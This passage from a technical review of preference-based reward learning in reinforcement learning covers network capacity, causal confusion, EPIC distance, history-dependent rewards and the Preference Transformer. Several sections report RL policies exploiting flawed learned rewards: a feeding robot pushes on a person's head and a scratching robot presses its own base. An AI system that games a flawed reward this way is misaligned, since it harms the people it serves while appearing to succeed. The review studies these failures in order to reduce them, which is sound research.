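| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

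In every row, the learned reward scored its own policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so these failures came from the learned reward and not from poor policy training. For Feeding with the large dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on the learned reward but −27 on the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129. Policy training was at fault in HalfCheetah, a running robot that was one of the study's extra tasks, when the large dataset was used. There the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward higher, at 816 against 191.

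The test pairs were too similar to the training pairs to expose the problem. Held-out trajectories came from the same policy as the training trajectories, with the same six levels of random action, and about 84% of all pairs in the large dataset compare two different levels. A reward that only penalises random-looking movement would get most of these right. It would be little help in judging which of two smooth movements is better, and a trained policy produces smooth movements.

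Tien and colleagues also measured how the learned reward responded to each input. In Feeding, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved towards the person's head and then past it, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once the spoon had passed the mouth. Even the smallest network could represent a reward that falls there. But presumably few trajectories in the data overshot the mouth, so few labels penalised overshooting, and a larger network doesn't supply that missing information.

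Accuracy was still useful for choosing between network sizes. Tien and colleagues report that accuracy on the validation comparisons tended to agree with how well the policies performed as network size changed. An accuracy of 95% is not very informative by itself, but if a larger network is less accurate than a smaller one on the same validation comparisons, that is a reason to prefer the smaller one.

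### Distance from the true reward

To compare the rewards without training a policy, Tien and colleagues used EPIC distance, a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had introduced. It first removes potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. For a reward R on a step from state s to state s′ with action a, it computes

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

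where m(x) is the average reward of a step from state x with a random action and a random next state, $\bar m$ is the average of m over random states, and γ is the discount factor. The random states and actions come from a chosen set. Any shaping term cancels out. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

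It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

On the states from reward training, the network with three layers of 256 units was slightly closer to the true reward than the one with layers of 128 and 64 units, with a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the states that came up during policy training, it was further away, with a distance of 0.707 compared with 0.598. Its correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 on the first set of states to 0.00 on the second, so the policy was using a reward that was uncorrelated with the true one. The smaller network's correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

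Gleave and colleagues proved a bound that shows why the first pair of distances gives so little assurance. The true reward lost by following the learned reward's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that neither the learned reward's best policy nor the true reward's best policy makes any step more than K times as often as it appears in the chosen set. If either policy makes a step that never appears there, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply. A policy that pushes a spoon past someone's head may well be in this position.

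*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness in how EPIC handles learned rewards. EPIC's adjustment pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's values for such steps are arbitrary, and Wulfe and colleagues found that these values could make the distances useless. This is less of a problem for Tien and colleagues, because their networks take only the current state and action as input, so an impossible next state can't affect the output. The adjustment still pairs states with actions that may never have occurred in them, though.

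A more serious problem is that distances on policy states depend heavily on which policy produced the states. What appears to be the same Feeding reward has a distance on policy states of 0.130 in one of the study's tables and 0.309 in another, although its distance on reward-training states is 0.165 in both. This difference is larger than the difference between the two network sizes. The study also doesn't report the task or the number of seeds used to compare the sizes.

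The same reversal occurred in Feeding when only the labels differed. Tien and colleagues trained one reward on error-free labels and another on labels from a teacher that mislabeled about 3% of pairs. The reward trained with errors was closer to the truth on reward-training states (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on policy states (0.164 against 0.130). A closer match on the training states is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will match the truth on other states, whatever the network's size.

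They also estimated how far policy training moved the agent away from the states in the comparisons, using a classifier trained to distinguish those states from the ones the agent visited. Going from three layers of 256 units to four layers raised this measure from 22 to 89 in Reacher and from 4.7 to 9.9 in Feeding. Going from the smallest network to three layers of 256 lowered it from 64 to 58 in Reacher but raised it from 25 to 33 in Feeding. Subtracting a penalty for this drift from the learned reward did not improve the policies.

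### The effect of inputs

The number of inputs also affects capacity, and in this study it had at least as large an effect as the number of layers. Tien and colleagues trained a linear reward for Feeding on three hand-picked inputs: the distance to the mouth, the number of particles in the mouth and the number on the floor. With 2,000 comparisons, the resulting policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. For Itch Scratching, a reward with two inputs gave 90.7%. Neural networks with all the ordinary inputs and up to 52,326 comparisons had reached only 60.3% on Feeding and 1.3% on Itch Scratching. The gap is very large, although the experiments also differ in the form of the model and the choice of pairs.

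They then added the ordinary inputs to the linear reward a few at a time. Success fell as the number of inputs grew, even though the hand-picked inputs were still included. The linear reward put a large weight on force. Successful feeding and scratching always involve some contact, while most failed attempts dropped the food or swung the arm through the air. The feeding robot learned to push on the person's torso or head, and the scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base.

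Many of the ordinary inputs are distractors, meaning that the true reward doesn't depend on them. They make up 8 of the 13 inputs in Reacher, 21 of the 40 in Feeding and 23 of the 42 in Itch Scratching. Removing them generally improved the policies. Feeding was an exception, because its main misleading correlation involved the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use.

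In Itch Scratching, the true reward requires the tool to touch the target at a point some distance from the last contact, without pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to work this out, including the tool's previous position and force. Even so, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and larger networks did not consistently help. When Tien and colleagues added a single input showing whether the robot had just made a scratch, performance improved drastically. The larger networks could probably have represented this feature, but they did not learn it from the comparisons.

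### Weaknesses of the evidence

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) cites the study as evidence that greater capacity can induce causal confusion, even with thousands of comparisons. This reading is fair, but it omits how much the result depended on the amount of data. There are also several reasons to treat the result as provisional.

In the eight-model experiment, Tien and colleagues trained a reward network of each size and then ran policy training with only three seeds. Policies trained on the same reward can vary a great deal, as Kim and colleagues found with the hopping robot. If there was only one reward network per size, a difference between sizes could also partly reflect the networks' random starting weights.

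It is also unclear how well the larger networks were tuned. One appendix describes a coarse search for training settings on the medium dataset. According to another, the settings were tuned carefully for each model and dataset size. If the first account applies to the capacity experiments, the larger networks may have done badly because the settings did not suit them. In the eight-model experiment, all models used the same regularisation, including a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum has many more terms in a large network, so the same coefficient doesn't regularise every size to the same degree.

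The labels came from an error-free script, which probably favours large networks because there were no mistakes to memorise. The offline design probably works against them, because no new comparisons could correct the reward when the policy moved into unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues also tested an online version. In each of its 50 rounds, the teacher compared ten new trajectories with each other and with the earlier ones. The reward models still had low test error, and the policies still performed poorly. This suggests that the offline design isn't the only cause of the failures, but the experiment doesn't show how new comparisons change the effect of network size.

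The choice of tasks may matter most. Tien and colleagues chose tasks where causal confusion occurs, and all of them involve moving the end of an arm to a target. In HalfCheetah, the true reward depends mainly on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs, and the learned reward was roughly right with the medium and large datasets. Larger networks may do less harm in walking and running tasks like HalfCheetah, which account for much of the published work.

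### More parameters in an ensemble

Extra parameters can also make a reward more reliable, depending on how the designer arranges them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compared a single reward network with an average of five networks of the same size. It tested each learned reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. This is a harder test than evaluating the policy trained alongside the reward, because a new policy starts with random behaviour and passes through states that the old one had long since stopped visiting.

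The environment was a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward by staying in one of the rooms. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so few comparisons covered it, and the single network sometimes gave very high rewards to cells there. Some of the new policies headed for those cells and ended up with almost no true reward, while others did better than the original policy. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original across 20 seeds. The networks tended to make their errors in different cells, so averaging lowered the mistakenly high rewards.

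The ensemble had five times as many parameters as the single network. Each of its networks had two layers of 32 units and took only the agent's cell as input, so the input weights for any cell that never came up in training kept their random starting values. A network for a robot takes continuous inputs and generalises between similar states, which makes its errors less likely to be independent. McKinney and colleagues say that the benefit may not carry over to larger problems.

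McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment shows that a learned reward can get worse without any change in capacity. They kept the network at two layers of 256 units and the number of comparisons at 2,000, but trained the policy for longer between rounds of comparisons. With 8 million total steps instead of 1 million, the original policy, trained alongside the reward network, got more true reward, while new policies trained on the frozen reward got less. In the longer run, most of the compared segments showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted to these segments and gave poor guidance to a policy that could not yet run. A test of network size that measures only the original policy's performance could miss this failure.

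### Later tests of size

No later study seems to have isolated the effect of width or depth in a feedforward reward network trained on comparisons. The survey by Yu and colleagues classifies reward models by the source of the reward, the mechanism that drives the agent and the way the model learns, but not by size. Several more recent experiments come close, but each changes something else or uses another kind of data.

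*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) varies width and depth separately, with everything else fixed, but it learns the reward from demonstrations rather than preferences. Average total reward was 4,170 with two layers of 256 units, 4,110 with two layers of 128, and 4,125 with a single layer of 256. These differences are at most 1.4%, about the size of the reported variation between runs. Shrinking the policy network lowered the total reward much more. The results suggest that a reward network can be fairly small without much loss, but none of the reward networks was larger than the default, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one overfits.

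Larger reward models failed in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025), where an agent in a small key-and-lock puzzle learns a reward model from the environment's rewards and requests a real reward only when it is unsure. A small reward model combined with a large Q-network worked best, while agents with large reward models never learned the task. The paper attributes this to the large models overfitting the first few rewards and becoming overconfident, so the agents stopped requesting more. Something similar could happen in preference-based methods that choose questions by uncertainty, since overconfidence would also lead to worse questions. But a numerical reward is much more informative than a comparison, so the sizes that failed in this puzzle can't serve as a guide for those methods.

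*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which does use comparisons, replaces PEBBLE's reward network with a design called state-action fusion and keeps the rest of the reward learning the same. The change made no meaningful difference to the policies on two walking tasks, with budgets that included 500 comparisons, or on two robot-arm tasks, with budgets that included 5,000. At least one change to the standard network's form therefore has little effect at ordinary budgets.

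Adding experts, separate subnetworks whose outputs the model combines, also makes a reward model larger. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares models with one, two and four experts while keeping the other settings fixed. Each expert has its own parameters and can specialise, so adding experts changes both the size and the form of the model. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four versions of the training loss with a hidden layer size of 256.

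With so little evidence, researchers choose very different sizes. The baseline reward models in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) have two layers of 64 units, the same as Christiano and colleagues used for robotics in 2017. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses six layers of 256 units for its control tasks, with 5,000 comparisons of segments up to 50 steps long. With 30 inputs each, the larger network would have about 337,000 parameters, 54 times as many as the smaller one.

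## Rewards that depend on history, and recurrent networks that learn them

A reward network, however large, can use only the information in its inputs. If a judge cares about earlier events that the current state doesn't record, a feedforward network given only the current state can't learn the judge's preferences, no matter how many comparisons it trains on.

### A key and a door

Write S for the set of states and A for the set of actions. A Markovian reward is a function from S × A to the real numbers. A non-Markovian reward is a function

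$$r : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R}$$

where the star stands for sequences of any length. At step t it takes the whole history s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t as input. The next state still depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a key in the left cell, nothing in the middle and a door on the right. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. A step at the door is worth 1 if the agent has already visited the key cell, and every other step is worth 0. The recorded state is just the agent's cell. Consider two histories:

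- key cell, move right; middle, move right; door, stay
- middle, stay; middle, move right; door, stay

Both histories end in the same state with the same action, but the last step earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A Markovian model can assign only one reward to staying at the door, so it must be wrong about at least one of the histories.

Comparisons can fail to reveal this error, because a Markovian model can rank the first history above the second by rewarding the agent for being in the key cell. An agent trained on that reward may stay in that cell forever.

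Some comparisons are impossible for a Markovian model to fit. Suppose one segment starts at the key, goes to the door and turns back, and another starts at the door, goes to the key and turns back:

- key, right; middle, right; door, left; middle, left
- door, left; middle, left; key, right; middle, right

If the agent starts both without the key, the first is worth 1 and the second 0. Yet they contain the same four state-action pairs, so every Markovian reward gives them the same total. The predicted probability is therefore always 0.5 and the loss ln 2, about 0.69, however many parameters the network has.

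Adding one bit of memory, k, to the state solves the problem. The bit starts at 0 and becomes 1 once the agent is in the key cell. With states written as (cell, k), the first segment includes (door, 1) and the second includes (door, 0). A reward of 1 for (door, 1) and 0 for everything else is Markovian in the larger state. A table of rewards grows from 9 entries to 18. The model can also reward the change in k, which happens only once, instead of rewarding time spent on the key.

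Remembering everything would take far more capacity. The corridor has about 2 × 10²⁴ possible 50-step histories, and a separate reward for each would be as useless for prediction as a table with an independent score for every segment. The designer can therefore choose the amount of memory, which is part of capacity, separately from the number of layers.

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges whose ratings or comparisons depend on an internal state that the learner can't see. If the learner treats the whole history as the state, one term in the regret bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The paper's algorithms for ratings make this term polynomial, because the environment's dynamics are still Markovian. The bound also contains the eluder dimension of the reward class, so a very flexible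 class of history-dependent rewards can still require a lot of feedback.

One of their examples is a combination lock that clicks after each digit if all the digits so far are right. With four digits and ten options for each, someone who can hear every click needs at most 40 tries, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need 10,000. The reward depends on the whole history in both cases, but feedback after each digit makes it much easier to learn.

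### Why history can matter

Some tasks need memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't received it yet. Such tasks usually need little memory, and particular events change what is stored. A designer who knows the events can add a few bits to the state and keep a feedforward reward network. Otherwise the model has to learn what to remember, which requires a recurrent network or a finite-state machine.

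In other cases the reward would be Markovian if the recorded state were complete. If a reward changes sign halfway through an episode but the state does not include the time, adding the step number makes the reward Markovian. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) describes the same technique for dynamics that change over time. If the state includes positions but not velocities, two successive positions are usually enough, so a feedforward network with a short window of steps is a reasonable choice.

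History helps only if it contains information about the missing variable. If a judge dislikes red cups and the history contains no information about colour, a recurrent network can't recover the colour, and the designer needs another sensor. When the information is uncertain, the reward model can use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unobserved states computed from the history. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) fits a reward to comparisons of trajectories described by beliefs and actions. The reward has only d weights, but the beliefs depend on an estimated model of the dynamics, so errors in that model distort the reward's features.

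The judge may also not add up the moments. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) cites the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one segment has four moments worth 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four worth 0, 0, 0 and 3. The first has the higher total, but a judge who averages the peak and the end gives the first segment 1 and the second 3.

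A history-dependent reward can imitate this judge. Let G be the judge's score for the segment so far, and give each step the reward

$$r_t = G(s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t,a_t) - G(s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

with G equal to 0 before the first step. These rewards add up to the judge's score for the whole segment, whatever the rule behind it. The labels alone therefore can't reveal whether the memory belongs to the task or to the judge, and Early and colleagues call the choice between the two framings a matter of taste.

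The difference matters for the policy, however. If judges give extra weight to the end of a clip, a reward that includes this bias depends on where the clips end, but the agent's episode isn't divided into clips. It seems better to put such a bias in the preference formula and leave it out of policy training. Kim and colleagues similarly use their weights for important steps to predict the preference, but give the policy the unweighted rewards. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should satisfy a judge's biases or try to correct for them.

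### Learning what to remember

Early and colleagues give the reward model a hidden state h, which it updates at every step. The total reward of a trajectory of T steps is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The model has to learn the reward function R, the update rule δ and the starting value h₀. In the corridor, h would be the bit k. The formulation assumes that h doesn't affect what happens next in the environment. If the door opened only for an agent with the key, the next state would depend on h too, and the formulation wouldn't cover the problem.

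They treat this as multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items rather than a single one. For example, a pathologist might mark a tissue slide as cancerous without marking the cancerous cells. Here the group is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is the trajectory's true total reward, which a script supplies. Training minimises the squared error in the predicted totals. The rewards of individual steps are used only to test the trained model.

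The study compares four models. The baseline is a feedforward network that scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three contain an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, adds and forgets:

- The embedding-space LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the total from its final hidden state. To get the reward for a step, Early and colleagues subtract the predicted total before the step from the predicted total after it.
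- The instance-space LSTM predicts a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds up these rewards, so training adjusts the step rewards directly.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but the part that predicts the reward also receives the features of the current step. The hidden state then needs to carry only information about the past.

In the four smaller tasks, the hidden state is just two numbers, and the models are nearly the same size. Going by the layer sizes, the feedforward baseline has roughly 5,000 parameters, the instance-space LSTM has about 670 fewer than the baseline, and the skip-connection version has about 350 more. A difference between the feedforward and recurrent models can therefore hardly be due to the number of parameters, which makes the study unusually good evidence about the effect of using history.

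### Tasks and reward errors

In these four tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the recorded state is only its position. In Timer, each step in a treasure zone gives a reward of -1 during the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. Key works like the corridor because the treasure gives no reward until the agent has visited the key zone. In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the value of the treasure, up to a maximum of 1, so the agent has to decide how long to charge.

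The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of a landing craft. The craft has to spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover, so the reward depends on how long the craft has been on the pad.

Early and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories for each of the smaller tasks. They collected them from an agent acting at random and limited how many could have the same kind of outcome. In Key, for example, the agent could miss the key in at most a quarter of the trajectories. This gives the models plenty of examples of each important case, but it requires knowing the hidden variable in advance, and a designer may not know it.

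The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over ten repeats, for Key and Dial. Dial is a simpler test in which each item turns a hidden dial up or down, and the item's reward is the dial's position multiplied by a given value.

| Model | Key, total | Key, per step | Dial, total | Dial, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
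| Instance-space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

In the Key task, the root-mean-square error in predicting a trajectory's total reward is 2.8 for the feedforward network and about 0.6 for the skip-connection LSTM. The embedding-space LSTM predicts totals slightly better, but its step rewards are nearly as bad as the feedforward network's. Accurate totals don't guarantee a good reward at each step, and policy training uses the step rewards. The skip-connection LSTM was the best on average across the five tasks.

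The skip-connection LSTM also tolerated bad labels fairly well. Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories in the four smaller tasks. At least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the LSTM did as badly as the feedforward network trained on perfect labels, except when measured by the error in Timer's step rewards.

In the Key task, the learned hidden states formed separate groups for having and not having the key. Although each hidden state was only two numbers, they also separated trajectories by the agent's starting side, which does not affect the reward.

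### Passing the memory to the policy

A policy that depends only on the current state may be unable to act well on a history-dependent reward, even if the reward is perfect. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the corridor and has three moves to reach the door with the key, so it must go left, then right twice. A policy that depends only on the cell has the same action probabilities both times the agent is in the middle. If the agent goes right from there with probability p, its chance of success is p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. A policy that also depends on k can succeed every time.

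Value estimates have the same difficulty. Without k, a Q-function has a single value for moving right from the middle, so it averages over visits with and without the key. That average changes when the policy fetches the key more or less often. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) accordingly defines a policy for such problems as a function of the whole sequence of states.

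Early and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy the reward model's hidden state. The reward model sits between the environment and the agent. At every step it updates its hidden state, attaches it to the environment's state and calculates the reward. The agent receives the combined state and the reward. The hidden state resets when a new episode begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs no other change.

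Early and colleagues tested the policies on the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden state did poorly, which shows that withholding the hidden state can cause failure on its own. Among the learned rewards, the skip-connection LSTM gave the best policies. In Timer and Lunar Lander, these policies outperformed those trained with the true reward and the true hidden state. At their peak, they earned about 200 for hovering in Lunar Lander, while policies trained with the other two LSTMs almost never earned anything for it. The researchers suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for the policy to use than the true one and that some errors in the learned reward helped the policy learn.

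The Lunar Lander results look more reliable than they are. Some reward models got stuck early in training, so Early and colleagues report only the five of ten with the lowest error on the true step rewards. A designer without the true rewards couldn't select models this way, but could probably identify most of the stuck ones from the error in their predicted totals, since few of them got that error below about 2.1. Early and colleagues also adjusted the output layer to discourage negative rewards, because they knew the task had none.

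Online training makes it harder to pass a learned hidden state to the policy. Each time new comparisons change the reward model, the two numbers in the hidden state can change meaning, and the policy has to adapt to both a new reward and a new input. PEBBLE's method of recomputing stored rewards would also need complete episodes, because the hidden state depends on all earlier steps. Early and colleagues trained each reward model only once, so they did not encounter these problems.

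A recurrent policy is another remedy. It keeps its own memory and doesn't depend on the reward model's hidden state, but it has to learn what to remember from rewards alone. In the corridor, it gets no signal that the key matters until it happens to fetch the key and reach the door, unless the reward model also rewards fetching the key. Some designers accept the mismatch and train ordinary policies on history-dependent rewards. Kim and colleagues did this, and most scores fell when they gave the policy some history as well. Ordinary policies can work when the current state contains most of what the agent needs to choose its next action.

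### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs rewards. A labelling function maps each environment state and action to an event, such as "key" or "door", or to no event. In the formal definition in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the machine's current state and the event determine its next state and the reward. When there is no event, the machine stays in its current state and outputs a default reward.

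The corridor task needs a reward machine with two states. It starts in "no key", where the event "door" gives a reward of 0 and the event "key" moves the machine to "has key". In "has key", "door" gives a reward of 1. As *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains, the environment's state and the machine's state are together Markovian for the task, so a policy that takes both as input needs no other memory. This is state augmentation again, but here a person can read and check the memory.

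A machine with few states also has limited capacity, because u states and e events give only u × e transitions and rewards to learn. An LSTM's hidden state is continuous and can store many irrelevant details, such as which side an agent started on. But somebody has to supply the machine's events. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) notes that earlier methods assume the high-level symbols and their connection to the environment's states are known. A designer who can write down the right events for a task like Itch Scratching has already done much of the work that a reward network is supposed to do.

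### From ratings to comparisons

Early and colleagues did not train on comparisons, and they left pairwise labels and human judges to future work. Kim and colleagues later trained a wider version of the skip-connection LSTM with the Bradley-Terry loss on human comparisons. This LSTM had a higher average score than the feedforward network in mazes and walking tasks but a lower one in robot-arm tasks.

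Kausik and colleagues show that when an algorithm for ratings is plugged directly into a problem with comparisons, the average shortfall of the two policies being compared may not shrink towards zero. They give a conversion that works for a large class of optimistic algorithms, but it has to use the inner workings of the original algorithm.

An algorithm can learn a finite-state machine largely from comparisons if the teacher is perfectly consistent. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, present REMAP, an algorithm that treats the value of each sequence of events as an unknown. Each comparison adds an equation or an inequality, and REMAP merges unknowns that must be equal. A solver then finds numbers that satisfy all the constraints, and REMAP proposes a machine. The teacher either accepts the machine or gives a sequence that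 it gets wrong, along with the correct value.

REMAP finds the smallest correct machine with a number of questions that grows only polynomially. No recurrent network has a guarantee nearly this strong, but REMAP's questions are much harder to answer. A person would have to check a proposed machine against every possible sequence, although checking random samples instead gives an approximate guarantee. REMAP also compares sequences by the machine's output at the end of each one instead of by total reward, and its proof assumes that every answer is correct.

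A more recent method, *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), uses a finite-state machine both to compare trajectories and to record the agent's progress. One version ranks trajectories by how many subgoals they completed in the right order, and breaks ties by the distance to the next subgoal. The reward model is an ordinary network that takes the environment's state, the machine's state and the action as input. Its loss is zero once the preferred trajectory's total predicted reward exceeds the other's by a set margin.

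The tasks include collecting a key, sword and shield before fighting a dragon on a grid. Alinejad and colleagues report that their policies often do better than policies trained with reward machines whose numbers a designer chose. The labels came from a reward machine rather than from people, and the same machine supplied the memory, so the experiments can't show whether a model could discover the memory from comparisons. In two of the six tasks, the ordinary state also includes much of the relevant history. The warehouse state, for instance, contains flags for completed subtasks.

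They also prove that the resulting policy is close to the best, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that the learned total rewards are close to the true totals on most trajectories. Fitting comparisons doesn't ensure this, because comparisons give the order of the totals but not their scale. The proof also assumes the same accuracy on the final policy's trajectories, which the compared trajectories may not cover.

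Short segments also make human comparisons harder. If the agent fetched the key before the clip began, a judge can't tell from the clip whether going to the door is good, and a reward model given only the clip lacks the same information. A judge who guesses will give inconsistent labels, and giving the model more memory won't help. The clip has to be long enough to include the earlier event, or the video has to show its result, such as a key in the agent's hand. If the video shows the result, the designer can usually record it in the state as well, and then a feedforward reward network is enough.

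## The Preference Transformer and the evidence for it

An LSTM compresses the past into a hidden state that it updates at every step. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer instead gives the reward model direct access to every earlier step in the segment. It also drops the assumption that a judge gives every step the same weight. They argued that people watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they rate a later one, and that a few remarkable moments influence them more than the rest.

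### From a segment to a preference

The input is a segment of H states and H actions. A linear layer turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers, so a segment of 100 steps becomes 200 vectors. A normalisation step puts these vectors on a common scale. The model then adds a learned vector for the position in the segment, using the same one for the state and action of each step.

These vectors go into a causal transformer, the design behind GPT language models. It computes three further vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value goes into the first position's output. "Causal" means that each position's output can depend only on that position and earlier ones. Kim and colleagues used one such layer with four heads, which are separate sets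 of queries, keys and values that work in parallel. The layer outputs one vector xₜ for each step, which can carry information from the start of the segment up to step t.

A second attention layer turns xₜ into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value that is a single number, r̂ₜ. This number is the reward for step t. The second layer isn't causal, so its output for each step i combines the rewards of the whole segment:

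$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\,\hat r_t, \qquad a_{it} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{q_i\cdot k_{t'}}}$$

The segment's score S is the average of these outputs, which is also a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$S(\sigma) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}$$

The weight wₜ is the average attention that step t receives. For example, suppose a segment has two steps, with rewards of 1 and 2. If the first step's attention is 0.25 on itself and 0.75 on the second step, and the second step's attention is 0.5 on each, the weights are 0.375 and 0.625. The score is then 1.625.

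The score replaces the total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the cross-entropy loss stays the same, but the steps of the preferred segment no longer share the credit equally. If the weights stay fixed, a small increase in r̂ₜ lowers the loss by (1 − P)wₜ times that increase, where P is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. A step with a weight of 0.5 therefore gets 50 times as much credit as a step with a weight of 0.01.

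### The standard model as a special case

Kim and colleagues describe their formula as a generalisation of the standard one. If r̂ₜ depends only on the current state and action, and every weight is 1, the score is the ordinary total reward. But the attention layer can't make every weight 1, because the weights in a segment always add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/H and the score is the segment's average reward. In a 100-step segment, the rewards have to be 100 times as large to give the same probabilities as the standard model.

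This factor doesn't change which policy is best. It also disappears before policy training, when Kim and colleagues rescale the rewards by the gap between the best and worst predicted totals in the dataset.

The transformer can thus approximate most rewards that a feedforward network can represent, and it can represent many others. Its approximation error should therefore be no larger, and may be smaller. The risk is estimation error, especially since some of the datasets contain only 100 comparisons.

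### What the policy receives

Kim and colleagues train the policy on r̂ₜ alone, without the weights. The weights depend on the whole segment, including later steps, so a step has no definite weight while an episode is still running.

Dropping the weights can change what the policy should do. For example, in a ten-step segment, a robot might walk towards a goal for nine steps and then flip over. The model might give each walking step a reward of 1 and the flip a reward of −1, with a weight of 0.5 on the flip and the other 0.5 divided equally among the walking steps. The weighted score would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the flip would cancel out all the progress. The unweighted rewards would add up to 8, so a policy trained on them would have little reason to avoid flipping.

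The comparisons can't rule this out, because they depend only on the products of weights and rewards. A flip with a weight of 0.5 and a reward of −1 contributes as much to the score as one with a weight of 0.05 and a reward of −10, but the second reward penalizes the policy ten times as much.

The amount of history also differs between the two stages. In reward training, the first step of a segment has no history and the last has 99 earlier steps. When Kim and colleagues assign rewards to recorded behaviour, they give the model a window of the last 100 steps and use its reward for the latest step. Anything before the window has no effect, so in the key-and-door task, a key the agent fetched 150 steps earlier would not affect the reward at the door unless the current state recorded it.

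### Datasets and labels

The main experiments use recorded behaviour from two public benchmarks, D4RL and Robomimic, and fall into three groups of four datasets:

- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. The "play" datasets come from a policy sent to hand-picked goals, and the "diverse" datasets from a policy with random starts and goals.
- In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward. The "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a policy did during training up to a middling level. The "medium-expert" datasets mix expert and mediocre behaviour.
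- In Robosuite, a robot arm has to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. The recordings come from either one skilled operator or six operators of varying skill.

The researchers labelled the comparisons themselves. They watched random pairs of 100-step segments, each three seconds long, and could call a tie. The medium mazes, the medium-expert datasets and the skilled-operator datasets had 100 comparisons each. The medium-replay and mixed-operator datasets had 500, and the large mazes had 1,000. (Hejna and Sadigh, who reused the locomotion and robot-arm labels, give a segment length of 50 for the skilled-operator datasets.)

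Under the written instructions, some faults mattered more than distance travelled. Labellers had to mark down an ant that had fallen over or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. They also had to mark down a hopper that landed unsteadily, even if it had travelled further.

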